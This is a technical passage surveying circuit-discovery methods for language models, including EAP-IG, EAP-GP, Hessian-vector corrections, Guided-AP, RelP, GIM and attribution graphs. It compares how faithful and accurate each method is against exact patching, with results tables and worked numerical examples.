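In 2024, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits found by ordinary edge attribution patching, EAP-IG and exact patching in GPT-2 small. The tasks were IOI, choosing a pronoun for a stereotyped profession, completing a date range with a later year (Greater-Than), naming a capital's country, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming the category a word belongs to (hypernymy). They scored all 32,491 edges with each method, built circuits of up to 2,000 edges and measured their faithfulness.

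| Task | EAP-IG compared with ordinary edge attribution patching | Exact-patching circuits |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Both level off at about 0.6 | Better, quickly passing 0.8 |
| Gender bias | Similar, and both pass 0.8 | Better up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | About 0.1 higher for small circuits | No clear advantage |
| Capital and country | At least 0.2 higher | No clear advantage |
| Subject–verb agreement | Much higher | Also much better than the ordinary method |
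| Hypernymy | Much higher | Less faithful than EAP-IG with KL divergence |

On IOI, EAP-IG fell well short of exact patching when the metric was logit difference, but not when it was KL divergence. On subject–verb agreement, ordinary EAP's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges because they left out the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. On hypernymy, Hanna and colleagues warn that the highly faithful EAP-IG circuit may have left out heads that work against the right answer.

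EAP-IG did not achieve this by estimating edge effects more accurately. Its total error was not consistently lower than the ordinary method's, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with exact patching. However, its scores correlated more strongly with the exact effects, and it usually identified more of the top 50 edges. This pattern makes sense if the method measures each edge's share of a joint change.

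The intermediate blends may not contribute much either. Hanna and colleagues tested a baseline that averages only the clean and corrupted gradients, and EAP-IG beat it on just one task, subject–verb agreement. The two-point average approximates the integral poorly, though. It gives −0.757 for the sigmoid patch from 6 to 0, and for the patch from 6 to −6 it is no better than ordinary attribution patching.

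### An adaptive path

*EAP-GP*, published in 2025, argues that many of the gradients computed along a straight path are wasted on flat regions. For one IOI edge, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. At each step, the paper's method computes how far the current output is from the corrupted output and moves the input in the direction that reduces this distance fastest. It then averages the gradients at the resulting points, as EAP-IG does.

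On GPT-2 small, EAP-GP produced more faithful circuits than EAP-IG in 34 of the 42 combinations of task and circuit size. For IOI circuits with 2.5% of the edges, faithfulness was 80.1% with EAP-GP, 62.4% with EAP-IG and 56.9% with ordinary edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP-GP took 232.5 seconds to run, compared with 49.7 for EAP-IG and 12.6 for EAP. For Greater-Than circuits of the same size, the paper's summary table reports 99.8% for EAP-GP and 97.6% for EAP-IG, but its detailed results reverse the order, with 98.98% for EAP-GP and 99.45% for EAP-IG. The paper does not compare these circuits with circuits from exact patching.

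Another problem is that the update formula divides each step by the length of its gradient, so every step has length 1. Five steps cover a distance of 5 however far apart the two inputs are, and the path need not end at the corrupted input. Adding steps makes the path longer but does not sample it more finely. This may be why faithfulness sometimes fell with more than five steps, although the paper attributes the drop to growing step sizes and noise near the corrupted input.

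### The Hessian-vector correction

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate with the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ. For one component, the algorithm is:

1. Run the model with the unpatched activation a and compute the gradient g = ∇M(a), keeping the computation graph for step 3.
2. Compute the ordinary estimate, g · δ.
3. Differentiate g · δ with respect to a, which gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ.
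4. Return g · δ + ½ δ · Hδ.

Adding the second-order term takes two backward passes. The corrected estimate is exact if the curvature is constant along the patch, but it can overshoot if the curvature changes. Suppose a patch raises the relative score in the sigmoid from 2 to 8. The true change in weight is 0.12, and the ordinary estimate is 0.63. The second-order term is −1.44, so the corrected estimate is −0.81, which has the wrong sign and a larger error than the ordinary estimate.

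The multi-step version divides the patch into K smaller ones, each of size s = δ/K:

1. Start with a total of zero and the unpatched activation.
2. At the current activation, compute g and Hs, and add g · s + ½ s · Hs to the total.
3. Move the activation by s and repeat step 2 until there have been K steps.

With five steps, the estimate for the patch from 2 to 8 becomes 0.097, and the one for the patch from 6 to 0 becomes −0.488. The method takes 2K backward passes. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error is at most L|δ|³/(6K²), so five steps reduce the bound 25-fold.

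Midpoint integrated gradients has an error bound of L|δ|³/(24S²) and needs only one backward pass per point. With equal compute (S = 2K), that bound is 16 times smaller. Zhang and Wang compared the multi-step correction with integrated gradients, using ten backward passes for each. The two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the multi-step correction did better on the other two.

### Results on attention heads

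The next table gives some of their results for attention heads. The error is again the average for the top five heads, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
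| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Not run |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | Not run |

Five steps remove most of the error for IOI in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to patches too large for a second-order approximation. On the factual tasks, five steps reduce the error by only 6% to 23% across all five models.

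The factual results are puzzling because integrated gradients along a single head's path and the multi-step correction should both approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On Gemma-2-2B, the two methods agree to within 0.1 percentage points but are about 41% away from the reference. This suggests that both have converged to something other than the exact effects. One possible cause is that the gradients and the exact patches covered different token positions. An abrupt jump between the sampled points could also cause errors in both methods, though probably not by the same amount. In Pythia-410M on IOI, the error of integrated gradients even rises from 17.26% with 10 points to 18.47% with 35. These results are weak evidence that factual recall is too nonlinear for such corrections.

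Zhang and Wang's headline result is that one step reduces the error for the top five heads by 72–90%. In their full table of 14 model–task pairs, however, the one-step reduction is 4–62% for twelve pairs, and the error increases for Pythia-410M on IOI. The remaining pair, Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, has a 92% reduction, but they state in a table note that Gemma's tokenizer is incompatible with that task.

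The 72–90% range matches a different set of results, the median errors across all heads and prompts. In GPT-2, for instance, the median error falls from 5.1% to 1.3%. Most heads have small effects that were already well estimated, so the median can improve greatly while the estimates for the few heads that define a circuit remain badly wrong. For the residual stream, where linear estimates are least accurate, the median error in GPT-2 falls from 42.1% to 14.2%.

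### Head 11 in layer 4

Attribution patching underestimates the effect of GPT-2's duplicate-name head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11). It estimates 0.174 when the exact effect is 0.765, and it ranks the head 27th instead of 7th. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

With the correction, a circuit of the top 20 heads would include L4H11 but a circuit of the top ten would not, and the corrected estimate is only about half the exact effect. After the reliability score flagged the head, a researcher could instead have used one more forward pass to patch it exactly and measure the exact effect of 0.765.

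Changes like this matter mainly near the cut-off for the circuit. On GPT-2 IOI, the share of the true top 20 heads that appear in the estimated top 20 rises from 95% to 100%. The rank correlation over all heads barely changes, from 0.568 to 0.567. In Pythia-410M, where the single step overshoots, the ranking of the top five gets worse.

### What an exact patch costs

Zhang and colleagues compared these corrections with exact patching on the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. They applied each gradient correction to 256 neurons with large estimates and left the other estimates unchanged. The table gives the IOI results, with the error as a percentage of the summed exact effects. Guided-AP, in the second-to-last row, is their own method.

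| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| One-step correction | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-step correction | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons with integrated gradients or five Hessian-vector steps took longer than running exact patches on all 14,336 neurons. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches. That comparison somewhat favours exact patching, because the patches ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time.

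A gradient correction can therefore compete with exact patching only if one calculation covers many components. The shared version of the Hessian-vector correction does this, but it mixes each component's own curvature with the interactions between that component and all the others.

### Learning shared errors from a few exact patches

Each exact patch gives a component's true effect and the error in its estimate. Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses these errors to correct the estimates for unpatched components. It relies on two regularities. On a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign, and across prompts for the same task, each component's estimate tends to be wrong in the same way.

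For a single prompt, Guided-AP patches a small sample of components from every level of the ranking and adds the median error to every unpatched estimate. It uses the rest of its exact patches on the largest estimates. In the Gemma tests, the sample took 64 of the 256 patches per layer. Suppose five sampled neurons have errors of −0.003, −0.002, −0.002, −0.001 and 0.050. The median is −0.002, so an unpatched estimate of 0.010 becomes 0.008. The outlier raises the mean error to 0.0084, and adding that would have moved the estimates for most neurons in the wrong direction. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

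In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual completion, compared with spending the same running time patching more of the largest estimates. The reductions were 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B. When Zhang and colleagues computed the reference effects with a more precise final step, the Gemma reductions fell to 10–23%, but most of that drop disappeared when the sample had the same precision.

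The error was already below 2% of the total effect before these reductions. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so Guided-AP mainly improves the many small estimates. This helps more when adding up effects or publishing a full set of scores than when making a shortlist. The time saved also depends on the task. On IOI, Guided-AP reached the target of an average error below 1% 7.9 times faster than patching the neurons with the largest estimates. On subject–verb agreement, patching 32 neurons reached the target in less time than Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP did not reach it.

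Average effects over many prompts can be corrected separately for each component. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact patches of attention heads across 50 calibration prompts, then added each head's mean error to its average estimate on new prompts. If a head's average estimate is 0.20 and its calibration errors average 0.05, the corrected value is 0.25. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, with no exact patches on the new prompts. The calibration covered only 13–18% of the heads, which shows that the errors are concentrated in a small share of them. Using the same 1,600 measurements directly as average effects gave 6 to 15 times as much error.

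### When a learned correction misleads

A correction reduces the error of an average effect only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 reduces its size to 0.05, but corrections of 0.25 and −0.05 both increase it to 0.15.

This condition can fail when calibration is biased. On each calibration prompt, Zhang and colleagues chose which heads to patch by the size of each head's estimate, so a head's recorded errors came from prompts where its estimate was large. Its typical error may be different. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the learned correction increased the error of the average effects by 52%, which they attribute to this bias. Patching each head on randomly chosen prompts would avoid the bias.

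They also tried learning the corrections from Hessian-vector products with random signs, which cover every head on every calibration prompt. This version reduced the error slightly on the same IOI task. On factual completion, it removed 46% of the error, less than the exact patches did. It estimates only the curvature at the start of the patch, and interactions between heads add noise to the estimate.

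The correction also works only if the errors recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues split the calibration prompts in half and compared each head's errors between the halves. The correlation was about 0.8 for factual completion, 0.69 for IOI and 0.6 for subject–verb agreement, where they found no reliable improvement in the averages. If a head's error is 0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the rest, its mean error is zero and there is nothing to correct, although every individual estimate is badly wrong. Such a head should be a high priority for exact patching, so Guided-AP predicts the size of each error separately from its sign when it chooses what to patch on later prompts.

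The single-prompt correction fails under similar conditions. To work, it needs sampled errors that mostly share a sign and lie close to their median, and the improvement must outweigh the loss from patching fewer of the largest estimates. In about half of the cases in the Gemma tests, fewer than three-quarters of a layer's errors shared a sign. The correction still lowered the error on at least 96 of the 100 prompts for each task.

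Where calibration successfully corrected averages, Zhang and colleagues project that it would need about 500 to 2,700 prompts to beat exact patching with the same computation. With 100 prompts, exact patching was better for every model and task they tested.

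## Corrections that change the backward pass

Researchers can also correct attribution patching without extra gradients or exact patches, by changing the rules of the backward pass. The forward passes stay the same. But where the backward pass would multiply by the true slope of a softmax, a normalisation step or an activation function, the code uses a different number. The estimate becomes

Δ̂ = ρ · δ

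where ρ, the result of the modified backward pass, takes the place of the gradient. Freezing the normalisation length is one rule of this kind.

These methods take about as much computation as ordinary attribution patching, but ρ is no longer the slope of M, so the estimate can be wrong even for a very small patch. Researchers judge the rules by how well the scores match exact patching or by how faithful the resulting circuits are, and the two tests can give conflicting results.

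### RelP's rules

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method for explaining a network's predictions. LRP treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant. RelP uses the coefficients from this process as ρ.

| Step in the model | What the backward pass treats as constant |
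|---|---|
| Normalisation | The divisor |
| Activation function, such as GELU(z) = z·Φ(z) | The factor Φ(z) |
| Gated product of two values | Half of the product, which halves the gradient |
| Attention | The attention weights |
| Linear layer | Nothing, in the basic version of the rule |

With Φ(z) held constant, the slope of GELU becomes Φ(z), the slope of the line from the origin to the current point on the curve. The next table compares this rule with the true gradient for four patches to a neuron's input.

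| Patch to the input | True change in output | Gradient estimate | RelP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | −0.841 | −1.083 | −0.841 |
| 1 to −3 | −0.845 | −4.33 | −3.37 |
| −0.75 to 1 | +1.011 | +0.001 | +0.397 |
| −3 to 1 | +0.845 | −0.048 | +0.005 |

The rule helps most near −0.75, where GELU reaches its lowest point and the true slope is almost zero. Because Φ(z) is always positive, the rule also gives the correct sign for the change in the neuron's output in all four cases. It helps little in the far negative tail, where Φ(z) is also nearly zero.

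Newer models contain gated products, because their MLPs multiply each neuron's activation by a second value computed from the same stream. Edin and colleagues use the same halving rule and explain it with a query of 4x and a key of 5x, which multiply to 20x². If a patch changes x from 3 to 0, the product falls by 180. The gradient predicts a fall of 360, because it counts the full fall once through the query and once through the key, and halving it gives the correct 180. But if the patch changes x from 3 to 2.9, the true fall is 11.8, the gradient predicts 12 and the halved gradient predicts only 6. In this example, halving helps only if the new value is closer to zero than to the old value. Edin and colleagues concede that a component may affect one factor more than the other, in which case dividing by two is too crude.

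The rules for activation functions and gated products are exact when the patch sets the value to zero. This suits LRP's original purpose of dividing up the output itself. But a patch between two matched prompts usually replaces one nonzero activation with another, so these derivations do not guarantee a better estimate.

The attention rule has a more drastic effect because it freezes the attention weights. Queries and keys influence the output only through these weights, so they all score zero. An earlier head that acts only by changing a name mover's query also scores zero. Jafari and colleagues list this rule but did not use it in their experiments, where the gradient passed through the softmax as usual.

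### RelP compared with exact patching

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, swapping the names in the corrupted prompt and using the logit difference as the metric. The table gives the correlation with exact patching, first for ordinary attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
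| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

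RelP did better than the ordinary estimate in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where the ordinary estimate was already very good. The weakest results came from the largest model, Qwen2-7B, where RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.622 with the exact effects and so explained only about 39% of their variation.

A few extreme components can largely determine a correlation. Jafari and colleagues report that the ordinary estimate is unreliable at the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, and that RelP is much closer to the true effect there. Correcting that one layer could account for much of the rise in correlation from 0.195 to 0.992. The correlation also doesn't measure scale, so it would be perfect even if every estimate were half the true effect.

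The experiment does not show which rule was responsible. Jafari and colleagues repeat Nanda's explanation that LayerNorm disrupts the linear estimate for the residual stream. However, Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small did not make attribution patching of the residual stream more accurate. This suggests that the activation-function rule contributed more, but testing each rule separately would settle the question. Tests on single heads and neurons would also help, because exact patching of a layer's whole output at each position already takes little computation.

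On smaller units, RelP sometimes agrees closely with integrated gradients. Jafari and colleagues used both methods to find circuits of sparse features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. RelP with one backward pass produced circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. In Pythia-1B, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that the two methods' top 50 neurons had 44 in common, and that both methods ranked all 18 neurons of the final circuit in the top 35.

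*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found much less agreement between RelP and EAP-IG, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The rank correlation between their scores for heads and MLP blocks was 0.36, and their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, meaning that 23% of the components in either circuit were in both. After subtracting the loss from zeroing a random set of components of the same size and type, zeroing the RelP circuits removed 11% of the model's original accuracy, compared with 56% for the EAP-IG circuits. For circuits of individual neurons, the two methods did about equally well, at 50% and 49%.

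One likely reason is that this version of RelP froze the attention weights, so its scores left out a head's effect on where later heads attend. But in this comparison RelP also used gradients from the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averaged gradients over blends of the two prompts, so the frozen weights may explain only part of the disagreement.

### Attention self-repair

Edin and colleagues address a different problem, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head attends to two positions that hold similar information. If a patch lowers one position's score, the softmax moves most of that position's weight to the other, and the head's output barely changes.

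Their proof applies the chain rule to the softmax slopes given earlier. As before, s_j is the attention score of position j and w_j is its weight. Write g_j for the slope of M with respect to that weight. Then

∂M/∂s_j = w_j(1 − w_j)g_j − Σ w_j·w_k·g_k

where the sum covers every position k other than j. The weights sum to one, so 1 − w_j equals the sum of the other weights, and the expression becomes

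∂M/∂s_j = w_j Σ w_k(g_j − g_k)

Each term is small if position k has little weight or if positions j and k are about equally useful to M. Now call a position significant if its weight is above some small threshold ε, and suppose that all significant positions have the same g. The terms between them are then exactly zero. Only the negligible positions remain, each with a weight of at most ε, so

|∂M/∂s_j| ≤ ε·w_j·Σ|g_j − g_k|

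where this sum covers only the negligible positions. The gradient with respect to the score can therefore be tiny even if g_j, the gradient with respect to the weight, is large.

For example, suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and M rises by 4 for each unit of weight on either of the first two positions and does not depend on the third. M starts at 3.96. The slope of M with respect to the first score is 0.495 × 0.01 × 4, or about 0.02.

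| Patch | Exact change in M | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the first score by 6 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Lower the first two scores by 6 each | −3.17 | −0.24 |

The linear estimate for a single patch is small because the exact effect is also small. This is another case of the OR circuit described earlier, so exact patching of one score at a time would also miss both positions.

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair among the 1% of attention weights that mattered most on each input, using a threshold of 0.01 and requiring the values of g to be nearly equal. They found it on every input, an average of 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together changed the output by more than the sum of their separate effects.

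### GIM

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), Edin and colleagues' method, deliberately estimates the effect of changing interacting values together. It makes three changes to the backward pass:

1. It recomputes the attention weights at a higher softmax temperature, which makes them more equal, and uses these weights for the gradient.
2. It freezes the normalisation divisor.
3. It halves the gradient where attention weights multiply values, where queries multiply keys, and at gated products in the MLPs.

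In the example with three positions, a temperature of 2 changes the weights to about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The slope with respect to the first score rises from 0.02 to 0.467 × 0.066 × 4, or about 0.12. This calculation leaves out the other two changes and any rescaling for the temperature. Lowering the score by 6 now has an estimated effect of −0.74. The estimates for the two single patches sum to about −1.5, which is much closer to the joint effect of −3.17, but the estimate for a single patch is 19 times its actual effect.

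No derivation shows that the temperature rule is exact. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature from results with one model on two datasets. They also tested each change by leaving it out, but only when scoring input tokens, because scoring circuits takes more computation. Leaving out the temperature change usually made the least difference. With Llama-3.2-3B on a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the tokens that GIM ranked highest reduced the model's output by 72% on average, with or without the temperature change. The reduction was 49% without the frozen divisor and 47% without the halving. Much of GIM's advantage may therefore come from these other two changes.

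### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), compares methods by the circuits they find. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object (MCQA) and school science questions (ARC). The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each method ranks the edges, and the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. It measures the faithfulness F(k) of each circuit, where k is now the share of edges kept, and combines the results into two scores:

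CPR = ∫₀¹ F(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − F(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that perform the task well. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, measures any difference from the full model, so lower is better. A circuit that leaves out components that work against the right answer might have a faithfulness of 1.8. That would raise CPR, but it would be as bad for CMD as a faithfulness of 0.2.

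Large circuits dominate both scores. Circuits with more than 20% of the edges account for 80% of the range of k, while those with less than 1% account for 1%. A random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25. A ranking whose circuits have zero faithfulness up to half of the edges would get the same score, because the calculation interpolates linearly from 0 at 50% of the edges to 1 at 100%. A researcher who wants a circuit of 200 edges should therefore look at faithfulness at that size rather than the overall score.

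GIM had the highest CPR in 10 of the 11 combinations of model and task that Edin and colleagues tested. Its average was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for ordinary edge attribution patching. On CMD, it did about as well as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones, and that this improves only its CPR because CMD ranks edges by absolute score. They also object that a method can do worse on CMD for correctly finding harmful edges, since a large negative score puts the edge in the circuit.

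A 2025 competition also used the benchmark, and three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The gains came from ensembles, which combine several methods' scores, and from regularisation, which limits how closely a method can fit its sample of prompts. One ensemble combined EAP-IG with a learned mask over the edges. Edin and colleagues list its CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small as 2.23, compared with 2.24 for GIM.

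### Faithful circuits and accurate effects

Zhang and Wang reached a very different conclusion about GIM when they compared its scores for single attention heads with exact patching. For the five heads with the largest exact effects, GIM's error was larger than ordinary attribution patching's on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2, the error was 55% for GIM and 18% for ordinary attribution patching. GIM's error was smaller only on Greater-Than in GPT-2, at 41% compared with 44%, but it identified slightly fewer of the true top heads there.

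Both results can be correct because Zhang and Wang patch one head while the rest of the model runs normally, whereas MIB patches every edge outside the circuit at once. In the three-position example, an accurate method gives each of the first two scores an effect of −0.04, so both would probably be left out of the circuit, which would then fail. GIM's estimate of −0.74 is badly wrong for either patch alone, but using it would keep both scores in the circuit.

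The benchmark results support this explanation. The next table gives CPR for five settings. The results for the five-step Hessian-vector correction come from Zhang and Wang, and the rest come from Edin and colleagues. The two papers' scores for their shared baselines differ by less than 0.1 in these settings, so it is reasonable to compare results across the papers.

| Model and task | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | Exact patching of each edge | Five-step correction | GIM |
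|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.30 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.21 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.29 | 3.20 | Not run | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 1.49 | 1.64 | Not run | 1.97 | 2.52 |

Exact patching has no approximation error, but on MCQA in Qwen its circuits score no better than those from the ordinary linear estimate and far worse than GIM's, so estimating each edge's individual effect more accurately would not fix this. It is unclear why the five-step correction, which should approach the exact effects, scores well above exact patching in both Qwen settings. Its remaining errors may happen to favour edges that work well together.

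The size of GIM's disadvantage on single heads is also uncertain. Zhang and Wang describe their version as removing a self-repair term from the softmax gradient, whereas Edin and colleagues describe a temperature change, and Zhang and Wang do not mention the other two changes. In another of their tests, on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Elsewhere, they report the same ranking scores for GIM and ordinary attribution patching on IOI in Pythia-410M, although GIM's error there is about 50% larger. Enlarging every score by the same factor would increase the error without changing the ranking, but it cannot explain a third table, in which GIM finds 72% of the true top five heads on this task and ordinary attribution patching finds 82%.

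Edin and colleagues agree that the right target depends on the question. They recommend estimating the joint effect if a patch would change several interacting attention scores, and the individual effect otherwise. GIM always assumes a joint change, an assumption they call naive. If a researcher checks GIM's top-ranked components with exact patches one at a time, both members of a redundant pair will look like false positives. Patching the suspected pair together avoids this mistake.

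### When relevance disagrees with leave-one-out

The leave-one-out effect of an input is the change in the output from removing that input and rerunning the model. This is exact patching with a blank replacement. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that LRP's rule for products cannot match this effect in general.

The product y = x₁x₂x₃ is 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. Setting any input to zero makes the product zero, so each input has a leave-one-out effect of 24. LRP instead splits the relevance of each pairwise product equally between its two factors, so the relevance each input receives depends on the order of multiplication.

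| Order of multiplication | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Relevance of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The two versions compute the same function, so any quantity defined by running the model must be the same for both. LRP gives x₁ twice as much relevance in one version as in the other, so it cannot be measuring such a quantity. The relevance scores add up to 24 in both versions, so keeping the total constant does not make the individual scores correct.

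The effect is also measurable in a trained network. You et al. built two versions of a small image classifier with linear attention, which has no softmax. The versions had the same weights and differed only in the order of two matrix multiplications. Their relevance scores correlated at 0.79 with each other and close to zero with the leave-one-out effects. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both versions, but those scores correlated at −0.37 with the leave-one-out effects. Consistency between equivalent networks is therefore necessary for a good estimate but not sufficient.

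You et al. tested two ways of handling attention in the language model BERT. On short film reviews, relevance scores had a correlation of 0.22 with leave-one-out effects when relevance passed through the softmax, and 0.52 when the attention weights were frozen. On longer reviews, freezing made almost no difference, raising the correlation from 0.25 to 0.26. The improvement was largest in the middle and later layers. Freezing can evidently improve scores for input tokens, which also influence the output through the values that heads copy. It cannot rank queries and keys, because it sets all their scores to zero.

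The proof directly concerns the equal split of products, which RelP used for the Qwen2 and Gemma models but not for GPT-2 or Pythia. The activation rule depends on a similar choice. GELU is z·Φ(z), and treating Φ(z) as constant gives a different slope than treating z as constant. RelP's high correlations on GPT-2 are good evidence that its choice works there, but they do not justify using the same rules on a new model or task without a check.

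### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs extend the idea of freezing. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a modified model in which the direct effects between features are exactly linear. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a wide network that imitates the original model's MLP layers with sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

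For each prompt, they then build a local replacement model:

1. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features.
2. Fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run.
3. At each layer and position, add a constant that makes up the difference between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output.

On this prompt, the replacement model gives the same output as the original. Between one feature and the next, every remaining step is a sum or a multiplication by a constant, so the input to a feature t is

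z_t = b_t + Σ a_s·c(s→t)

where b_t is a constant and a_s is the activation of an earlier source s, such as a feature, a token embedding or one of the added error terms. The coefficient c(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t that do not pass through another feature. Each product a_s·c(s→t) is the strength of an edge in the graph, and the edges and the constant add up exactly to the feature's input.

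For example, suppose two sources have activations of 2 and 1, their coefficients are 0.5 and −0.3, and b_t is 0. The edges are 1.0 and −0.3, and the input to the feature is 0.7. Halving the first source reduces the input to 0.2, as the graph predicts. Removing the first source reduces the input to −0.3, which switches the feature off, so its output is 0 instead of −0.3. Each feature's input is linear in the source activations, but its output depends on a threshold. A feature that is off for this prompt is not in the graph, although a patch might switch it on.

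Within the replacement model, these direct edges have no error from the curvature of the softmax, normalisation or the neurons' activation functions. The corresponding errors now appear as differences between the replacement and the original:

- The frozen attention weights cannot respond to a patch. When an attention score fell from 6 to 0 in the earlier example, the exact effect through the weight was −2.0 and the gradient predicted −0.06. The frozen model predicts 0. In IOI, the graph can show a name mover copying "Mary" but not why it attended to "Mary" instead of "John".
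- The normalisation divisor cannot respond either, so the graph misses effects such as those of GPT-2's confidence neurons.
- The transcoder does not reproduce the MLPs perfectly. The error terms correct its output on the original prompt, but they have no inputs in the graph and stay constant when a researcher changes a feature. The transcoder can also produce the right output by a different route from the one the MLPs use.

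The added constants make the two models match on the unpatched prompt no matter how poor the transcoder is, so a match there is no evidence that the graph is right.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoid the transcoder by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons. This removes the reconstruction error, because the forward pass is still the original model. Their rules, which are close to RelP's, freeze the attention weights, the normalisation divisor and the ratio of each activation function's output to its input, and halve the gradients at gated products. The activation functions still introduce error, because the frozen ratio would change under a real patch. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard subject–verb agreement test.

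Freezing matters more for dividing a feature's effect among edges than for estimating its total effect. Zhang and Wang patched sparse features at two layers of GPT-2 small on IOI and found that ordinary attribution patching already correlated above 0.999 with exact patching.

### Testing a graph with interventions

Researchers test an attribution graph by changing features in the original model, where attention, normalisation and the MLPs can all respond. Ameisen and colleagues suppress or amplify features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Arora and colleagues did a similar test with neurons on the task of naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, for which a model can first identify the state. They found small groups of neurons that represented this intermediate step, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

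An additional run can show where a prediction error comes from. Suppose the graph predicts that suppressing a feature will lower M by 1.2. The researcher suppresses it in the original model twice, once with the attention weights and normalisation divisors held at their original values and once with everything allowed to change. If M falls by 1.0 in the restricted run and 0.4 in the unrestricted one, the 0.2 gap between the prediction and the restricted run comes from replacing the MLPs, including features that switched on or off. The 0.6 gap between the two runs comes from attention and normalisation, so a better transcoder would not reduce it.

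Amplifying a feature to several times its normal activation can push the model into states that no ordinary prompt produces, and a large effect in those states is weak evidence about the model's behaviour on the original prompt. Replacing the activation with its value from a matched prompt is a closer test of that behaviour.

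## How prompts, metrics, thresholds and seeds change the circuit

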